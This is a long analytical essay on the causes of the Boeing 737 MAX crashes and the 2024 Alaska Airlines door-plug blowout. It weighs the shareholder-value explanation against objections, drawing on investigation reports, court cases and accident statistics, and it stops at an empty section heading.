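Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Boeing's design was the catalyst, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. They included a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly and missing entries in the maintenance log. The investigators also found weaknesses in the pilots' flying, use of checklists and communication. The same weaknesses had come up in their training, according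 to the report's findings in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, though wrong, were consistent with industry guidelines. The assumptions are therefore weaker evidence of Boeing's priorities, since a company with no interest in its share price might have followed the same guidelines. Following them is less of an excuse for doing nothing about a test result that contradicted the assumptions.

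The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification rather than the crashes. It found that the FAA could not properly assess MCAS because Boeing had not presented it as one complete function. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives, which supports the survey. The review is useful because its members were not involved in the dispute between Democrats and Republicans, although the FAA was examining its own work.

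Investigators disagree more about flight 302. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrates on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that the report did not sufficiently consider what the crew did, as AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reported. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopians about MCAS but wanted more analysis of the time before MCAS first activated. It wrote that the crew's "inadequate actions" in that period had contributed to the accident, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Both agencies suggested that Ethiopian Airlines hadn't adequately trained its pilots in the procedure Boeing recommended after the first crash.

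They also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian report blames an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thinks something hit the sensor, most likely a bird.

Each country has an interest in the answer, because Ethiopia's government owns the airline and Boeing is American. The NTSB, however, is independent of both Boeing and the FAA. Some people involved in the investigation went further than either foreign agency and concluded that the pilots' performance mattered more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. That is hard to accept as a judgement on the MAX, because two crews at two airlines lost control within five months after the same software responded to a false reading. The thrust setting and the decision to turn the motor back on still deserved more attention. But pilots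 make mistakes, particularly when several alarms are going off, and Boeing was supposed to design the aircraft with that in mind.

### The board

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, accusing the board of failing to monitor safety before and after the crashes. On 7 September 2021, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss that claim.

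Delaware law makes it hard to hold directors responsible for a disaster they didn't know was coming. Shareholders have to show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system to monitor the company's most important risks, or that they ignored clear warnings. According to the complaint, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no procedure for reporting hazards to the directors. The judge, Morgan Zurn, held that these allegations were enough for the case to continue.

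She had to assume that the allegations were true because the case had not gone to trial, and it never did. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting fault, and their insurers paid. Records show that the board had no safety committee until 2019. But it's only an inference that a better-informed board would have learned about MCAS, since even the chief engineer didn't know how it worked.

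The suit complicates the argument against shareholder value. The pension funds that brought it alleged that directors had neglected safety and so harmed the company they were supposed to look after.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government. The charge concerned what Boeing had said about MCAS to the FAA group that decides on pilot training, so it related to the same goal of avoiding simulator training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance.

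The agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Critics considered that much too generous. This statement is the best official support for the view that a few employees were to blame, but it was part of a negotiated settlement, and prosecutors had not tested it at trial. They tried one individual, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

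Later that year Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that those who died were victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that honest disclosure would have led to training that would have prevented the crashes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), by Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families. This is the strongest official finding that the concealment caused the deaths, but it came from a hearing about the families' rights, not from a criminal trial, and it is still uncertain what the training would have included.

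In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had violated the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge. Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The families' money comes to about $1.3 million for each person who died.

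O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025 (eTurboNews, *Families of Boeing 737 MAX Crash Victims File Emergency Appeal*). He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to reject it. Prosecutors had told him that a jury might acquit Boeing (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

The families appealed. At the hearing, Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families actively supported the deal (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, there will be no trial, which might have put Boeing's managers under oath about why the company wanted MCAS out of the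 manuals.

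## Objections to the shareholder-value explanation

Because there was no trial, nobody has had to prove in court why Boeing played down MCAS. The financialization explanation is therefore still one of several explanations of the same facts. Some objections would refute it if correct, while others accept most of it and add something else that went wrong.

### The old Boeing had dangerous designs too

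People who blame the merger tend to admire Boeing as it was before. McMillan opens his book on Boeing's decline with the management writer Jim Collins, who says that Boeing's people used to ask what they could build, not what it made sense to build. The 737's rudder suggests that the pre-merger company could be as stubborn about a dangerous design as the later one.

On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines 737 was about to land at Colorado Springs when it flipped into a dive, killing all 25 people on board. On 8 September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. The rudder, a hinged surface on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. The 737 was the only airliner whose two rudder control systems merged in a single hydraulic valve, according to CBS News. If the valve jammed, the rudder could move opposite to the pilot's command. The NTSB concluded in March 1999 that such a jam had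 probably caused the Pittsburgh crash, and in June 2001 that the same thing had happened at Colorado Springs, as the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported.

The 737's earlier rudder problem was uncomfortably similar to MCAS. In both cases, a single part could fail and make the aircraft act against the pilots' commands, and a second aircraft crashed before anyone fixed the fault. According to The Seattle Times' *The 737's Rudder-Control Concerns* (1995), pilots around the world had filed hundreds of reports of rudder movements they hadn't commanded, but nobody had tallied or analysed the incidents.

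Boeing's response was also similar. Washington Post reporter MacMillan writes in *When an airplane design is questioned, Boeing gets defensive* that after the 1991 crash the company declined to make the rudder modifications the NTSB had recommended. After the 1994 crash, it built a case that a pilot had overreacted to turbulence and slammed his foot on a pedal. The FAA eventually ordered a new rudder system for every 737, and Boeing finished the work in 2008.

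Peter Goelz, a former NTSB official, told MacMillan that Boeing found it very hard to look critically at a problem like the rudder because it believed it had designed a good plane. He is describing engineers' pride, which has little to do with the share price. Former employees said that Boeing's outside law firm taught new staff to "watch your language" when writing about safety, and that lawyers suggested avoiding words like "failure". Any manufacturer that victims' families can sue has a reason to be careful about what its staff write, whoever owns it.

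Defenders of the financialization explanation can answer that it only requires the old Boeing to have been better than the later one, not faultless. The rudder fault was also much harder to find than the danger in MCAS, which a Boeing test pilot had run into in a simulator six years before the first crash. Some of the rudder jams left no marks on the valve, according to the pilots' union submission in AVweb's *USAir 427*, and the Pittsburgh investigation took more than four years.

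The production breakdown of 1997, the old management's other failure, is weaker evidence for this objection. It shows that Boeing could pursue market share recklessly before McDonnell Douglas's managers had much influence, but the breakdown led to late aircraft rather than fatal crashes.

To settle the matter, someone would have to compare how Boeing handled engineers' warnings on the 777, which it developed before the merger, with how it handled them on the MAX. That would take internal records from the 777 programme like those the House committee obtained for the MAX. If Boeing's managers dismissed as many warnings in 1993 as in 2013, the merger changed much less than its critics think. Until that comparison is made, the rudder accidents are a good reason to be less confident that Boeing's safety work, particularly its willingness to admit mistakes, deteriorated after 1997.

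### Engineers were in charge

Boeing's leadership is hard to reconcile with the claim that its trouble came from accountants taking over from engineers. Phil Condit, who announced that Boeing would judge its managers by shareholder return, was an engineer who had led the development of the 777. Dennis Muilenburg, who ran the company during its largest buybacks, was also an engineer and had spent his whole career there.

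This objection refutes the claim that accountants ruined Boeing, but it weakens the financialization explanation far less, because that explanation doesn't depend on what managers studied at university. An engineer whose bonus depends on profit margins has the same reason to protect them as an accountant does.

Boeing's 2015 change of chief executive was a rough test of whether putting an engineer in charge makes a difference. Muilenburg, an engineer, took over from James McNerney, who was not one by background, and payouts to shareholders kept rising. Boeing neither cut buybacks sharply nor launched a new aircraft, either of which would have suggested that the chief executive's training mattered a great deal. Promoting engineers is therefore probably a weak safeguard if the company leaves its targets and pay plans alone.

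### Airbus re-engined an old design too

Airbus has public shareholders, competes with Boeing for the same customers and also chose to fit new engines to an existing narrow-body. Its A320neo has not had a disaster like the 737 MAX's. Anyone who thinks a stock-market listing is dangerous in itself has to explain this difference.

Airbus has shareholders too, but a company can have shareholders without being managed mainly for their benefit. Several European governments own stakes in Airbus, and governments care about jobs and factories as well as dividends. But Airbus also started with a more modern aircraft, which could by itself explain its better record.

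Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The third introduced electronic cockpit displays and better navigation, and the fourth added fly-by-wire controls, in which computers relay the pilots' commands and can keep the aircraft within safe limits. Airbus puts the MAX in the third generation and the A320 family in the fourth, along with Boeing's 777 and 787. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. No fourth-generation jet had a fatal loss-of-control accident in that decade, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*.

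Airbus has a product to sell here, since its own aircraft made 79 percent of the fourth-generation flights in 2025. The third generation also includes much older designs, such as the MD-80. Boeing's figures, below, show almost the same fatal accident rate for the 737 NG as for the original A320 family, so a 737 with traditional controls can be about as safe. (The A320's figure does include accidents from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when flying was more dangerous.)

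The comparison with Airbus depends on how it paid its managers while they developed the A320neo, how much cash it had promised to investors, and what its engineers did when they found problems. If its managers faced targets like Boeing's and still tested the aircraft properly, then such targets are not enough to produce an aircraft like the MAX. If they faced much gentler targets, the comparison supports the financialization explanation.

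### What the accident rates can show

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts hull losses (accidents that write off the aircraft) from 1959 to 2025 and gives their rates per million departures.

| Aircraft | Fatal hull losses | Fatal hull-loss rate | Rate for all hull losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100/-200 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 21 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
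| 737 NG | 11 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| A320 family before the neo | 14 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each generation of the 737 was safer than the last until the MAX, whose fatal hull-loss rate is more than three times the NG's. But the MAX's rate depends heavily on when you calculate it. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021), which ran to the end of 2020, put the rate at 7.12 based on the same two crashes. The rate has since fallen by 96 percent because the aircraft has flown millions more times without another fatal hull loss. Most of those flights used the revised MCAS, so they provide no evidence of how dangerous the original version was.

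Even the number of early flights is uncertain. Boeing's rate of 7.12 implies about 280,000 departures. KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported 650,000 flights, which would give a rate of about 3.1. Todd Curtis, a former Boeing safety engineer who runs the website AirSafe.com, told the station that the MAX might need a decade or more to match the previous 737's record. The MAX had made about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025, and would need about 25 million in total, with no more fatal hull losses, to bring its rate down to 0.08.

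Two crashes were still enough to suggest that something was wrong with the aircraft. If the original MAX had been as safe as the NG, we would expect 0.052 fatal hull losses in 650,000 flights. Assuming accidents happen independently and at random, the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 770, or about 1 in 4,000 for 280,000 flights. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because people only do this calculation for aircraft that have crashed. But the conclusion doesn't depend on them, because investigators found that the same software contributed to both accidents.

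It is much harder to draw conclusions about the two manufacturers. *Statistical Assessment of Safety Levels of Railway Operators* (2020) describes an exact test for comparing small numbers of accidents, which works for aircraft as well as trains. By the end of 2025, the MAX and the A320neo had three fatal hull losses between them, and the MAX had made about 23 percent of their combined flights. If the two were equally safe, each accident would have had a 23 percent chance of involving a MAX, and the chance of at least two of the three involving one would be about 13 percent (3 × 0.23² × 0.77 + 0.23³). On their lifetime records alone, we can't rule out that the two aircraft are equally safe.

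The sample for testing the financialization explanation is even smaller, because it consists of Boeing's designs rather than their flights. Boeing's table lists three types that it developed after the merger (the 787, the 747-8 and the MAX), and one of them had a fatal design flaw. Fatal flaws from before the merger include the rudder valve and a thrust reverser (a braking mechanism) that deployed in flight over Thailand in 1991, killing all 223 people on board. These are too few cases to show a trend.

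Boeing's table shows no hull losses for the 787 because Boeing is leaving out the Air India crash until investigators establish the cause. Airbus leaves it out too. IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes it, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). With so few accidents, counting or omitting one can greatly change an aircraft's record.

Flying as a whole became safer while Boeing was making its largest payouts. The worldwide fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. That doesn't clear Boeing of blame, since most of the aircraft in service were older designs, and the rate also depends on airlines, airports and pilots. Two of the 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025 involved the MAX, and they accounted for 346 of the 1,115 deaths on board.

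### The rules favour old designs

A manufacturer that updates an existing aircraft can keep parts that would not meet the rules for a new one. In the USAir investigation, the pilots' union complained that the 737's rudder controls, first certified by the FAA in 1967, did not meet the current requirements on malfunctions. Airlines also save money when their pilots can move to the new version with little training. These advantages would also appeal to a manufacturer owned by a family, a government or its own workers.

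Boeing's history supports this objection. Before it turned to shareholder-value management, the company had already updated its 1960s 737 design twice, with the 737-300 series and then the NG.

But those updates were safer than the aircraft they replaced, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. The rules gave Boeing a reason to choose the MAX over a new aircraft, but they didn't prevent it from connecting MCAS to both sensors. The training rules explain more, because they gave Boeing a commercial reason to describe MCAS as a minor change. Someone at the company still had to decide that avoiding simulator training was worth keeping pilots ignorant of the system.

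Boeing's records on the 737-300 and the 737 NG would also help test this objection. If employees in the 1980s and 1990s also played down new features to avoid extra training, the training rules are probably more to blame than the buybacks. If they told regulators and pilots everything, something about Boeing changed while the incentive in the rules stayed much the same.

### It was an ordinary engineering mistake

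Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016 without repeating its failure analysis. Any organisation that changes a complicated design in stages can make this kind of mistake, because each change looks small to the people making it. Boeing's assumptions about pilots also followed industry guidelines. Its failure to present MCAS to regulators as one complete function may have been deception, but the same thing happens when many teams each document their own part of a system.

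This is probably the most serious objection, because the link between commercial pressure and the single sensor is still an inference. A version that blames the pilots is less convincing. According to Boeing's figures, the Ethiopian Airlines crash was the only fatal accident involving an airline from eastern or southern Africa between 2016 and 2025. That makes it hard to believe that the region's pilots were likely to cause an accident, though the number of flights there is small.

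Proponents of the financialization explanation can accept that engineers make mistakes everywhere and argue that commercial pressure made Boeing worse at catching them. They don't have to claim that a manager ordered a dangerous design. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer who filed an internal complaint in 2019, wrote of "a suppressive cultural attitude towards criticism of corporate policy". He filed the complaint after the crashes, when people at Boeing were looking for causes, but the survey of authorised representatives had already found signs of pressure in 2016.

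The reason nobody repeated the failure analysis in March 2016 is unknown. An email showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for it because of the schedule would be strong evidence for the shareholder-value explanation. If nobody thought of repeating it, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor would look much more like an ordinary mistake, and the commercial motive would explain only why pilots knew so little about the system.

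### Boeing had too little competition

After the merger, airlines that lost patience with Boeing had only Airbus to turn to, so Boeing could get away with being careless. On this view, the regulators who approved the merger did more harm than the shareholders. The travel writer Gary Leff adds in *Boeing's Crisis*, published on View from the Wing, that the federal government is Boeing's largest customer and subsidises its exports, both of which protect it further.

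Customers found it hard to punish Boeing. After the second crash, Lion Air suspended deliveries of its 737s and considered switching to Airbus, as The Conversation reported. But by 2025 Boeing was winning more orders than Airbus.

But Boeing's worst failure, the MAX, came in the part of the market where it was most worried about rivals, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if weak competition had made it careless. Boeing launched the MAX in a hurry after losing a large order to Airbus, and it avoided simulator training partly to keep customers from leaving. McDonnell Douglas was also such a weak competitor in airliners by 1997 that its disappearance can't have reduced the pressure on Boeing much.

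A stronger version of this objection is that weak competition made the payouts possible. In an industry with five healthy manufacturers, a company that returned all its free cash flow to shareholders and put off designing its next aircraft would soon lose its customers to the others. Boeing could do both for years. The lack of competition was therefore a contributing cause alongside shareholder-value management, and evidence from more competitive industries would show how much difference it makes.

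### Shareholders lost money too

Leff mainly argues that Boeing's strategy can't have been good for shareholders, because they did so badly out of it. He sees no real conflict between the short and the long term, because a share price already takes distant profits into account. The way to make shareholders rich was to build aircraft that airlines wanted to buy. He concludes that Boeing pursued shareholder value incompetently, and that critics who want it to care less about its shareholders have misdiagnosed the problem.

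Several of his readers commented that he should have asked how the decisions affected the executives. To see why that matters, suppose a manager can save $100 million a year by cutting back on testing, but this creates a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion accident. The expected cost is $200 million a year, so shareholders who understood the risk would reject the cut. But a manager who stays for four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before an accident. If investors can't see the risk and value the company at 20 times its profits, the cut also adds $2 billion to its market value.

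Investors failed to see the risk at Boeing, whose market value rose sharply in the three months before the second crash. A share price can reflect only the dangers that investors know about, and they know less about flight-control software than the engineers do.

The reply is weaker if managers didn't know what risk they were taking. If the MAX's chief engineer really didn't know about the single sensor, short-term pay can't have persuaded him to accept the danger, though it may have made him and his superiors less inclined to look for it. Evidence that managers turned down safety work they knew to be worthwhile would support the reply, while evidence that they were simply ignorant would make Leff's charge of incompetence look more accurate.

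Leff's argument mainly affects the choice of remedy; it doesn't justify shareholder-value management as Boeing practised it. If the problem was how Boeing measured and rewarded value, paying executives over longer periods and giving directors better information about safety might help, even at a company that still puts shareholders first.

### Hindsight and the choice of Boeing

Many investors thought Harry Stonecipher's remark about running Boeing like a business was good sense when he made it in 2004. For a time Boeing became "a Wall Street darling", in Peter Robison's phrase, which McMillan quotes. Stonecipher's remark sounds like a confession now because we know that the MAX crashed. Even the people who warned about Boeing's direction before the crashes, such as L. J. Hart-Smith and the striking engineers, didn't predict that the company would sell an aircraft with a fatal software flaw.

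Finding buybacks and profit targets at a company after a disaster is also weak evidence that they caused it. If 90 percent of large American companies followed shareholder-value management, about 90 percent of those that suffered a disaster would have followed it too, even if it had no effect on safety. Boeing is famous because its aircraft crashed, so we would also need to know how often companies with the same practices avoided disaster, which only studies of many firms can show.

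Documents from inside the MAX programme have less of this problem. The 2013 minutes about how to describe MCAS record a commercial motive before the crashes. But a search as thorough as the House committee's would probably turn up some embarrassing emails about cost at most large companies. The minutes are persuasive because they concern MCAS itself. A general complaint about penny-pinching from the same archive is much weaker evidence.

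### Which objections would refute the explanation

Two of these objections would refute the financialization explanation if they were true. If the old Boeing ignored warnings as often as the new one, then safety work did not decline under shareholder-value management. If the same engineers would have made and missed the MCAS mistake without commercial pressure, then the decline didn't cause the crashes. The rudder accidents and the gaps in the MAX records give both objections some support, but neither has been proved.

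The comparison with Airbus refutes only the cruder claim that a stock-market listing leads to disaster. The careers of Condit and Muilenburg, both engineers, refute the claim that the trouble was a shortage of engineers at the top. Shareholders' losses show that Boeing failed at its own goal of increasing shareholder value, but pursuing that goal could still have caused the damage.

The certification rules made it profitable for Boeing to present the MAX as a version of an old aircraft, and the lack of competition let the company put off building a new one. Pay plans and promises to investors may still have made its managers keener to take advantage of these conditions, but if both contributed, shareholder-value management deserves a smaller share of the blame.

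## The 2024 door-plug blowout and Boeing's attempted recovery

Boeing suspended its buybacks in April 2019, so the years since then are a rough test of the financialization explanation. If payouts to shareholders had been damaging Boeing's safety work, ending them should eventually have helped. But on 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because someone had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

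The test is a poor one, though, because Boeing stopped the payouts in a crisis, which isn't the same as deciding to judge its managers differently. David Calhoun, a General Electric veteran who had sat on Boeing's board during the largest buybacks, became chief executive in 2020, and the company's debts gave it a pressing reason to build more aircraft.

### How the aircraft left the factory without its bolts

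The MAX 9's fuselage has openings for extra emergency exits, which airlines need only if they fit a lot of seats. On other airlines' planes, including Alaska's, a panel called a door plug fills each opening. Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when its left plug came off, leaving a hole about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

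The bolts stop the plug from sliding upward off the fittings that hold it against the cabin pressure. Without them, the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, too little for a routine inspection to catch. Investigators said even one bolt could have prevented the blowout (Michigan Public, 2025).

The accident investigators' final report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs what happened at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, in September 2023:

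- 1 September: Boeing records five damaged rivets in the frame beside the plug. The fuselage had arrived the day before from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, according to Flightradar24.
- 6 September: Spirit's workers record that they have replaced the rivets. A Boeing inspector finds that they have only painted over them. Spirit later said its mechanic had confused the aircraft with another.
- 8 to 11 September: Spirit declares the damage acceptable, and Boeing disagrees.
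- 17 September: Boeing's managers discuss how to reach the rivets. An entry in the factory's log warns that if workers have to remove anything, they must create a record first.
- 18 September: Someone opens the plug, at the latest by 10:53 in the morning.
- 19 September: Someone closes the plug early in the evening, when none of the employees who specialise in doors are on duty. A photograph shows no bolts in three of the four positions. The fourth is out of view.
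- 20 September: An inspector signs off the rivet job by checking the paperwork, without looking at the aircraft. Wall panels already cover the plug.

Boeing's rules require a "removal record" whenever workers disturb something that inspectors have already accepted. The record cancels the earlier acceptance, lists the steps for putting everything back, and requires a final inspection. Nobody created one for this plug, so nobody inspected it after workers closed it.

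The National Transportation Safety Board never learned who opened the plug, who closed it or why there was no record. Seventeen people from the production line gave interviews, and none said they knew. Boeing kept its factory video for only 30 days.

The investigators could explain why the mistake was easy to make. Opening a plug was an unusual job, and the most experienced member of the 24-person door team, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave both days. The four colleagues the investigators interviewed had each worked on these doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. Boeing trained its door team mostly by having new employees shadow experienced ones, with no list of tasks they had to master. But everyone interviewed had created removal records for other jobs, so their inexperience with plugs doesn't fully explain the missing paperwork.

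Boeing's written instruction on removals was also hard to follow. Employees had repeatedly failed to comply with it for at least ten years before the accident, and the FAA had accepted corrections that didn't work. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's "failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight", and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

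Boeing's files contained removal records for 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when workers had opened or removed a plug during production. Because the search relied on paperwork, it couldn't have found any openings that, like this one, had no removal record.

### Spirit AeroSystems

In 2005 Boeing sold its plant in Wichita, Kansas, which became Spirit AeroSystems and then supplied Boeing with 737 fuselages. The sale could have improved Boeing's return on net assets, but that doesn't prove Boeing sold the plant for that reason.

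Quik Tek, a supplier to Spirit, had installed the damaged rivets. In 2023 Spirit kept 26 locally hired contractors at Renton to deal with faults like these. They couldn't open the plug, because only Boeing's employees were allowed to remove finished work, and they couldn't see the log in which Boeing was tracking the problem. Replacing five rivets took more than two weeks. L. J. Hart-Smith had warned in 2001 that outsourcing creates this kind of work for the company that assembles the aircraft.

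Spirit's bad rivets led to the repair, but Boeing was responsible for putting the bolts back. Two departments of one company could also have argued about the rivets, and the missing record would have been just as dangerous. Outsourcing therefore better explains why someone had to open the plug than why the plug left the factory unsecured.

Boeing bought back Spirit in December 2025 and said the purchase underlined its "commitment to safety, quality, and production stability" (Boeing). Jay Malave, Boeing's finance chief, said in March 2026 that defect rates had since fallen 40 percent from their 2025 level, according to KIRO 7's *2025 was a ‘good year for the Boeing company’*. The figure is encouraging, but it covers only a few months and comes from the company that had just made the purchase. Boeing also briefly paused 737 deliveries that month because a badly calibrated machine had caused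 a wiring fault. About 25 aircraft each needed roughly three days of repairs. Malave said the fault had never endangered a flight.

### What the expert panel found

Seven weeks after the blowout, a panel of industry and government experts published a review of Boeing's safety culture that Congress had ordered in 2020. The panel had first met in March 2023, before the accident. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and the results of seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

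The panel found a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and everyone else. Boeing had set up a confidential reporting system, Speak Up, in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded and resolved those reports systematically. Managers might also have to investigate reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report anything.

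Boeing had moved its authorised representatives, who numbered more than 1,000, away from the design engineers' chain of command, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought a manager could still retaliate through the representatives' pay or their place in the order of layoffs. It asked Boeing for figures showing whether such reforms were working, but Boeing didn't provide any.

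The panel's most useful finding for the financialization explanation concerns human factors, the study of how people use machines and make mistakes with them. It called Boeing's cockpit work on the 757 and 767 in the early 1980s the "gold standard". The specialists' influence later declined because Boeing reorganised, dispersed and cut its staff and moved its headquarters. Critics of shareholder-value management complain about such decisions, and human factors specialists might have questioned Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly to MCAS. However, the panel did not measure the decline or tie it to the MAX.

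The panel's evidence has other weaknesses. The panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative. It had no comparable interviews from before 2019 and didn't study another manufacturer, so it can't show whether Boeing was getting better or worse, or how unusual Boeing was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which might have made them more guarded.

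The panel also examined executives' pay. In 2022, product safety determined only about 4 percent of their annual bonus. The safety condition in their long-term awards that year required them to complete a training course. Boeing had made some stronger changes after the crashes, including a rule that let it take back bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety. But an executive deciding whether to delay a delivery in 2022 still had much more to gain from the rest of the bonus formula than from the safety portion.

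The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In 2025, the NTSB still thought Boeing needed another independent review of its safety culture. This was one of 19 new recommendations in the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, which also called for proper on-the-job training and a redesigned plug.

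### The production cap and the repair of the factories

The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the blowout, which gave Boeing less reason to hurry because it couldn't raise output above that limit. Fuselages move along the production line on a schedule, and workers can postpone an unfinished job to a later stage, which Boeing calls "traveled" work. The Alaska aircraft kept moving along the line while its rivet work was unfinished, and workers installed insulation, panels and seats everywhere except around the plug. Postponing work keeps the line moving, but someone has to remember what is missing and may have to remove finished parts to reach it.

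After the cap rose to 42 a month in October 2025, Boeing hoped to reach 47 around the middle of 2026, but it couldn't make wings fast enough, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026). It now expects to stabilise at 47 by early 2027. Malave also said in October that Boeing would leave longer intervals between future increases. Even 47 a month would be fewer than the 52 it was building before 2018.

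Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun as chief executive in the summer of 2024. Boeing was already in trouble, and a machinists' strike then stopped production for weeks. *Boeing CEO Kelly Ortberg sees more work on company turnaround in 2026* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that the company used up $14.3 billion in cash in 2024 and auctioned off assets. It also sold new shares. In the third quarter of 2025 Boeing lost $5,339 million, or $7.14 a share, which implies roughly 750 million shares. It had about 756 million at the end of 2012, before it spent $43 billion on buybacks, so by this measure it had undone them.

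Tully (2026), in *Como o novo CEO da Boeing tirou empresa da crise de acidentes*, credits Ortberg with bringing operational discipline, a focus on engineering and cultural change. Boeing's investment is easier to check than these changes. It spent $3.0 billion on property, plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.0 billion in the same period of 2025 (Boeing), and has opened a fourth 737 line in Everett, Washington. Homendy said in June 2025 that Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). Her assessment is more credible than the company's because her agency had just spent 17 months investigating it.

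The public still has little information for judging Boeing's factories. The most useful figures, if Boeing reported them the same way every quarter, would be the number of jobs it postpones on each aircraft and the number of faults its inspectors find after the work is supposedly finished.

### Boeing's position in late 2026

With the MAX 7 and MAX 10 certified, Boeing's main remaining certification problem is the 777X, its new version of the 777 wide-body. In October 2025, Boeing delayed the first delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge, according to *Earnings* (South, 2025). A year later, it was still aiming for 2027 but was dealing with an engine problem.

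Boeing's finances are recovering slowly. The forecasts below are Malave's, from CAPA's *Boeing CFO forecasts USD2bn free cash flow for 2026* (2026).

| Year | Free cash flow, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 2024 | −14.3 |
| 2025 | −1.9 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 2 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 3 |
| 2028 (forecast) | 6 |
| 2029 (forecast) | 10 |

Boeing's free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was −$0.4 billion, so it needs about $2.4 billion in the last three months to meet its forecast. Its airliner division lost $697 million in the third quarter. Debt fell from $54.1 billion at the end of 2025 to $45.9 billion in September.

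Investors are impatient, and Boeing's shares fell 9.6 percent on the day of the October results because of weaker expectations for future cash flow, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Boeing Q3 2026 Earnings*. This suggests that Boeing's managers are accepting a lower share price as a result of their slower production plans, which makes the plans more credible than a statement about putting safety first.

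Boeing had not resumed buybacks or ordinary dividends by the middle of 2026. It will have a real choice about whether to resume them later in the decade if its free cash flow approaches $10 billion a year. Malave has ruled out launching a new aircraft any time soon because, he says, the market, the technology and Boeing itself aren't ready. Ortberg also expects the next narrow-body to come later than planned, according to Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*. Boeing has gone seven years without buybacks and still isn't launching a new aircraft, which suggests that buybacks were never the only obstacle, though its debt now limits what it can afford.

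### Three readings of the blowout

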